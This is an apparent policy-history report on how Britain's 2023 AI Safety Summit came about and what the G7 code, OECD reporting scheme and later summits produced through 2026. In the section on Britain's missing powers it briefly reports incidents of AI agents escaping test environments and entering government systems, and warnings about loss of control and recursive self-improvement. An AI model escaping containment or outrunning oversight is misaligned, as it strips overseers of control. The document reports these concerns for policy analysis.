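In June 2023, the government described the British summit as continuing work the G7 had begun, but a summit can "build on" earlier discussions without resulting from them. The press release also mentions the extinction statement and the Downing Street meeting with the three company heads, but does not rank them or state when Sunak decided to hold the summit. Britain had a diplomatic reason to emphasise the G7, because Japan was leading the Hiroshima AI Process and the other members would have found it harder to support a rival British project.

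Sunak gave a different explanation in 2026, when Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, interviewed him for "AI's Mythos Moment", an episode of the podcast *Tools and Weapons*. He said the summit came out of the visit by Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. They told him that their technology was improving faster than they had expected, and that political leaders needed to prepare for its risks. He thought about it overnight, then told his team that they had to act. He wanted "a dedicated forum" for AI, separate from the G7 and G20, and private companies would have to attend because they were developing the technology.

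Sunak recalled that some officials were nervous about organising such an event in about six months, but that Biden's support during the Washington visit helped. The documents from June match his account of Biden's support. They also match his view that existing summits were not enough, since he and Biden had agreed in the Atlantic Declaration that governments needed to go beyond current efforts.

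The rest of Sunak's account may be true, but it is weaker evidence than a document from the time. He was speaking three years later, and he placed the decision in "early '23", although the meeting took place in late May. By 2026 he was also an adviser to both Microsoft and Anthropic. He was speaking to Microsoft's president, and he described Anthropic's chief executive as one of three men who responsibly warned a government about their own products.

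Two people who knew about the meeting have also contradicted him. They told TIME that the conversation began politely with the economic opportunities, and that Sunak surprised his visitors by saying he wanted to talk about the risks. They said he also invited the visitors to a summit that Britain was already planning, which would mean the idea did not originate at the meeting.

This version has a problem with dates. The sources said Sunak asked the three men why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, but the Center for AI Safety did not publish its statement until six days after the meeting. Sunak may have known about it in advance, since signatories had to agree to it before publication. Or the sources, speaking more than a year and a half later, may have combined two conversations, in which case they could also have assigned the invitation to the wrong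 one.

Officials who worked on the summit have said little to settle who or what prompted it. Chloe Smith was at the meeting and oversaw the first preparations. In PoliticsHome's *Former Tech Secretary Hopes AI Safety Summit Sparks "National Conversation" On Regulation*, she explained only why the government thought a summit was worthwhile. She said there was a "gap" for Britain to fill on "safety at the frontier", and that its strength in technology put it in "a trusted position from which we can convene people".

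Matt Clifford, a technology investor who became one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, attributed much of what happened in 2023 to the prime minister's convictions. In ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*, he said Sunak believed there was "a limited window of time to act" and that Britain was small and nimble enough to use it. But Clifford worked on the summit for only ten weeks, so he did not witness the decisions made in May.

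The other representative, Jonathan Black, was a former G7 and G20 "sherpa", the official who negotiates on a leader's behalf before a summit, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Jonathan Black*, though he was a fellow at Oxford when the government chose him for the AI summit. His appointment shows that Downing Street wanted someone with experience of G7 diplomacy, but it links the AI summit to the Hiroshima talks only loosely.

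Sunak was clearly interested in international action on AI before the company heads' visit, as his remarks at the Council of Europe and on the way to Japan show. The visit could well have persuaded him to hold a separate summit with companies present, and the two weeks between the visit and the announcement would help explain why he had no date or venue. The Hiroshima summit more likely gave him a reason to think other leaders would attend his.

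## What the British and G7 efforts produced, June 2023 to December 2026

On 30 October 2023, less than five months after Sunak announced the British summit, the G7 leaders published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The summit opened two days later at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre north of London.

### The G7 code of conduct

In October 2023 the Hiroshima AI Process produced eleven guiding principles for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems, and an International Code of Conduct that gave more detailed advice on the same eleven points. In December the G7 added a twelfth principle and extended the list to people and organisations that deploy or use AI.

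In *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), Bogen, Kerry and colleagues describe the code as voluntary guidance that encourages developers to take 11 actions over the life of a system. Under the code, developers should identify and reduce risks before and after release, partly through outside testing, and publish what the system can and cannot do. They should also watermark or otherwise label AI-generated content where the technology allows. *The Gender Code* (2025), a study of how international AI agreements treat gender, lists incident reporting, data quality and the protection of personal data among the other points. It also notes that neither text mentions gender, although the general call to reduce risks could extend to discrimination.

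These guardrails are voluntary commitments that went further than the May communiqué, but a company can ignore them without breaking any law. As in May, the G7 let each jurisdiction take its own approach, so Britain could keep its white paper unchanged.

### Reports to the OECD

In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, G7 ministers promised to find a way to monitor who applied the code. They gave the job to the OECD, which launched a reporting scheme on 7 February 2025, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Organisations answer questions about their own practices, and the OECD publishes the answers.

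The first version had 39 questions in seven sections. Organisations explained, for example, how they tested for risks, protected their systems from attack, handled incidents and told users that content was AI-generated. The OECD warns that it does not verify the reports, and that recognising an organisation does not certify that it complies with the code.

By 19 November 2026 the OECD had listed 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. They came from about 44 organisations, many of which reported twice, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and a preparatory school in South Korea. The list has no reports from Meta, Elon Musk's company xAI or any Chinese developer. No report is listed under the United Kingdom, although the parent company of London-based Google DeepMind has reported.

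More than 50 organisations pledged to use version 2.0 of the scheme when the OECD (2026) launched it in May. Fewer than half had filed a report by 19 November. Those that had not, including Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank, had broken no rule, since the OECD accepts reports at any time.

The OECD's (2025) analysis of the first round covered 20 organisations, all of which had chosen to take part. It found that many were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, and that large technology firms were generally ahead. However, watermarking and similar tools remained limited beyond some of those firms.

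Bogen and colleagues were more critical. They read 24 reports, received 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the scheme. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages and were hard to compare, because some organisations described particular models and others company-wide policy. Most answers were "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or other results, and most did not clearly separate current practices from plans. The researchers attributed some of this to the questions, which often covered whether an organisation did something but not how. They still thought the exercise useful, partly because writing a report can help a company find gaps in its procedures.

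Version 2.0 has more structured questions, with separate ones for organisations that develop models, build applications or deploy AI. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) judged it an improvement but found that it still has no questions about which risks an organisation faces or which safeguard addresses which risk, so a company could describe its whole risk management process without naming any risks.

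Saeri and colleagues compared the scheme to early climate reporting, which was also voluntary and inconsistent. When Britain later required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8 per cent relative to European peers. This is a good argument for compulsory reporting, although emissions are much easier to measure than the risks of an AI model. For now, the scheme gives customers and journalists public statements they can use to judge a company, which the G7 had not provided in May 2023.

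### The Evian summit

The G7 leaders returned to AI at their summit in Evian, France, in June 2026. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026), a preview written on 16 June by Kirton of the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, described a closing session between the leaders and the heads of major AI companies. It was the second time G7 leaders had given private companies a formal session at a summit, after a meeting with internet executives in 2011.

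Kirton thought two recent shocks would push the leaders towards a common approach. Anthropic's Mythos model had revealed weaknesses in governments' cybersecurity, and Washington had just cut off foreign access to the most advanced American models. Kirton attributed the cut-off to an executive order. According to Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026), the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June, and they returned on 1 July. The United States imposed this limit without the other G7 members, and Anthropic was legally required to obey it at once.

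Kirton was optimistic about the G7's record, calculating that members had complied with 74 per cent of their AI and quantum commitments. For the digital commitments of the 2025 summit in Canada, average compliance was 91 per cent. However, these scores measure whether governments did what they had promised, and some promises, such as holding talks, are easy to keep.

### Sunak's speech of 26 October 2023

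Five months after the headlines about guardrails, and a week before the Bletchley summit, Sunak explained his policy at the Royal Society in London. He said that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate" (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). This was consistent with what he had told reporters on the plane, although the May headlines could have suggested that a British law was coming.

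He gave two reasons. He wanted a presumption in favour of innovation, and he asked how anyone could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". But he did not think governments should just trust the companies. Developers were the only people testing their models for safety, did not always know what the models might become capable of, and were under pressure to compete. He said that they should not be "marking their own homework" and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security.

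Sunak proposed that the government test AI models before writing laws about them. He announced an AI Safety Institute that would examine new models for dangers ranging from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. He also said the taskforce's £100 million was more than any other country had spent on AI safety, though ministers had first presented the money mainly as an economic investment.

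Sunak's argument for testing first is reasonable, since a government that cannot measure a danger will struggle to set a sensible limit on it. But testing alone does not let a government act on what it finds. Sunak relied on what he called "privileged access", which companies had given Britain voluntarily and could withdraw.

### What came out of Bletchley Park

The United States, China, the United Kingdom, the EU and 25 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank. They agreed that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and that countries should work together to understand the risks. The declaration has no legal force and sets no limit on what a company may build. Sunak had not asked for binding limits in his speech, where he said that countries first needed a shared understanding of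 the risks.

Getting China to sign was the main diplomatic achievement. Sunak had defended inviting China by saying that a serious strategy had to try to engage all the leading AI powers. The Carnegie Endowment found that China's leaders had since repeatedly praised Bletchley, and that the country's premier and foreign minister had called for measures to prevent loss of human control. Chinese researchers were also growing more concerned about catastrophic risks, so the summit was probably only one influence.

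On the second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading AI companies that governments should help test new models before and after release. Of the results of Bletchley, this came closest to a guardrail on the companies, but it was voluntary and gave no government a legal right to see a model or stop its release.

The AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, carries out Britain's side of this work. It has technical expertise but no power to regulate. In 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham credited Sunak with establishing it and called it "a global asset".

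Sunak had also proposed an international panel of experts, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to report on the state of AI science. Governments at Bletchley supported the report, and Yoshua Bengio became its chair. According to the law firm Hill Dickinson in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, which was published on 3 February 2026 with the backing of over 30 countries. Governments still decide on guardrails themselves, with the report as common evidence.

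### The guest list and the focus on future risks

Just before the summit, more than 100 trade unions, charities and researchers called it a missed opportunity in an open letter to Sunak. They thought the guest list favoured large technology companies and the government was neglecting harms that workers and communities already faced, such as discrimination by algorithms.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee made a related criticism in February 2024. According to SCL, a British society for technology law, the committee said that government policy had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. It wanted more attention to economic opportunities and to near-term security and social risks. It also warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which companies gain too much influence over the rules meant to govern them.

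The defence think tank RUSI, in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, saw Bletchley's narrow focus as a strength. The UN, the OECD and other bodies were already working on wider social questions, and Bletchley complemented them by taking seriously the companies' stated aim of building artificial general intelligence. This is a better response to criticism of the agenda than to criticism of the guest list.

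Events have since given both sides some support. By November 2026, the AI Security Institute was warning the prime minister that AI might soon advance faster than people's ability to control it. Two months earlier, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had described existing harms in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), including sexualised deepfakes of women and girls and prisoner profiling that disproportionately affects ethnic minorities.

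### Seoul, Paris and Delhi

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks setting out the thresholds at which they would consider risks intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. These commitments were more specific than any that companies had accepted at Bletchley, though each company would set its own thresholds.

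The French government called its summit in Paris in February 2025 the AI Action Summit, dropping the word "safety", and gave it a much broader agenda. About 60 countries and international bodies signed the final declaration, including China, but Britain and the United States did not. The British government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address national security. The G7's reporting scheme, which Britain and the United States both supported, was launched at the same summit.

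India held the fourth summit in Delhi in February 2026. After a trip to India, presumably for the summit, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told a parliamentary committee that the central question there had been how to combine adoption and innovation with trust, security and safety, according to a UK Parliament transcript. That question was closer to the white paper's than to Bletchley's focus on extreme risks.

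### The powers Britain still lacks

Britain had no law on frontier AI safety in November 2026. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the AI Security Institute's research but noted that the institute was "not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation did not guarantee that the institute would see models before release, that companies would disclose incidents, or that anyone would act if the institute and a company disagreed about safety.

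The MPs identified ten gaps in British powers and protections. Among other things, the government could not:

- require a company to give it access to a model;
- require evidence that a model was safe before its release;
- make companies report serious incidents;
- restrict or stop the deployment of a dangerous model.

They were also concerned about models that anyone can download, because a developer cannot take back the copies. Whistleblowers needed better protection, and people harmed by AI needed clearer ways to get redress.

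The committee recommended a combination of measures, including targeted laws, a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm and an international convention. Like ministers in the white paper, its members argued that Britain would miss the benefits of AI if people did not trust it, but they concluded that building trust required legislation. The MPs thought recent incidents, in which AI agents had escaped from test environments and entered government systems, had damaged this trust. They also acknowledged that Parliament's power is limited because American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction.

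The Joint Committee on Human Rights had reached a similar conclusion in September. It found the law "patchy and confused", with many regulators but no single body to coordinate them, and asked for comprehensive legislation. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government's reply of 20 November emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators. The Labour government was now defending Sunak's policy from March 2023.

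### Burnham's call for global guardrails

On 30 November 2026 Burnham, who had been prime minister for about four months, told a committee of senior MPs that nations had to "draw a line in the sand" and agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI with little or no human involvement. The day before, the AI Security Institute had written to him that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it stressed that this was highly uncertain.

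The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), called his proposals "four key guardrails":

- people can control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

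The first three resemble parts of the G7 code, but Burnham went further on outside checks. According to the transcript that the MP Liam Byrne published, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside the AI companies. Byrne asked whether the companies would accept such principles, and alleged that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham answered that people in the industry, including at Anthropic, had told him intervention was needed. He said they were worried that "there are not the guardrails, to use President Trump's phrase", and he hoped to start "a conversation about global guardrails".

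Burnham wants the G20, a larger group of major economies that includes China, to adopt his principles as a "Manchester Compact" at a summit there in November 2027. He accepted that governments might have to act sooner. Barker (2026) also thought the timetable could change considerably, in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* The AI Security Institute was to publish proposals for international standards before the G20's meeting in Miami. A Foreign Office minister wrote in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that full details of Britain's priorities would follow the Miami meeting.

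Business Quarter reported that Burnham indicated international principles should come before a British AI bill, for which the government has no timetable. The government has promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and extend the rules to data centres. These rules would be binding guardrails against some uses of AI by attackers, but Burnham admitted that the bill does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI.

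*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Chatham House, 2026) supported using the G20 presidency to secure global guardrails against loss of control, but warned that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. Both belong to the G20, which makes it a more suitable forum than the G7 for such an agreement, though agreement there is also harder to reach. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a summary of a Politico report by the Greek news site Enikos, listed American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight schedule among the obstacles.
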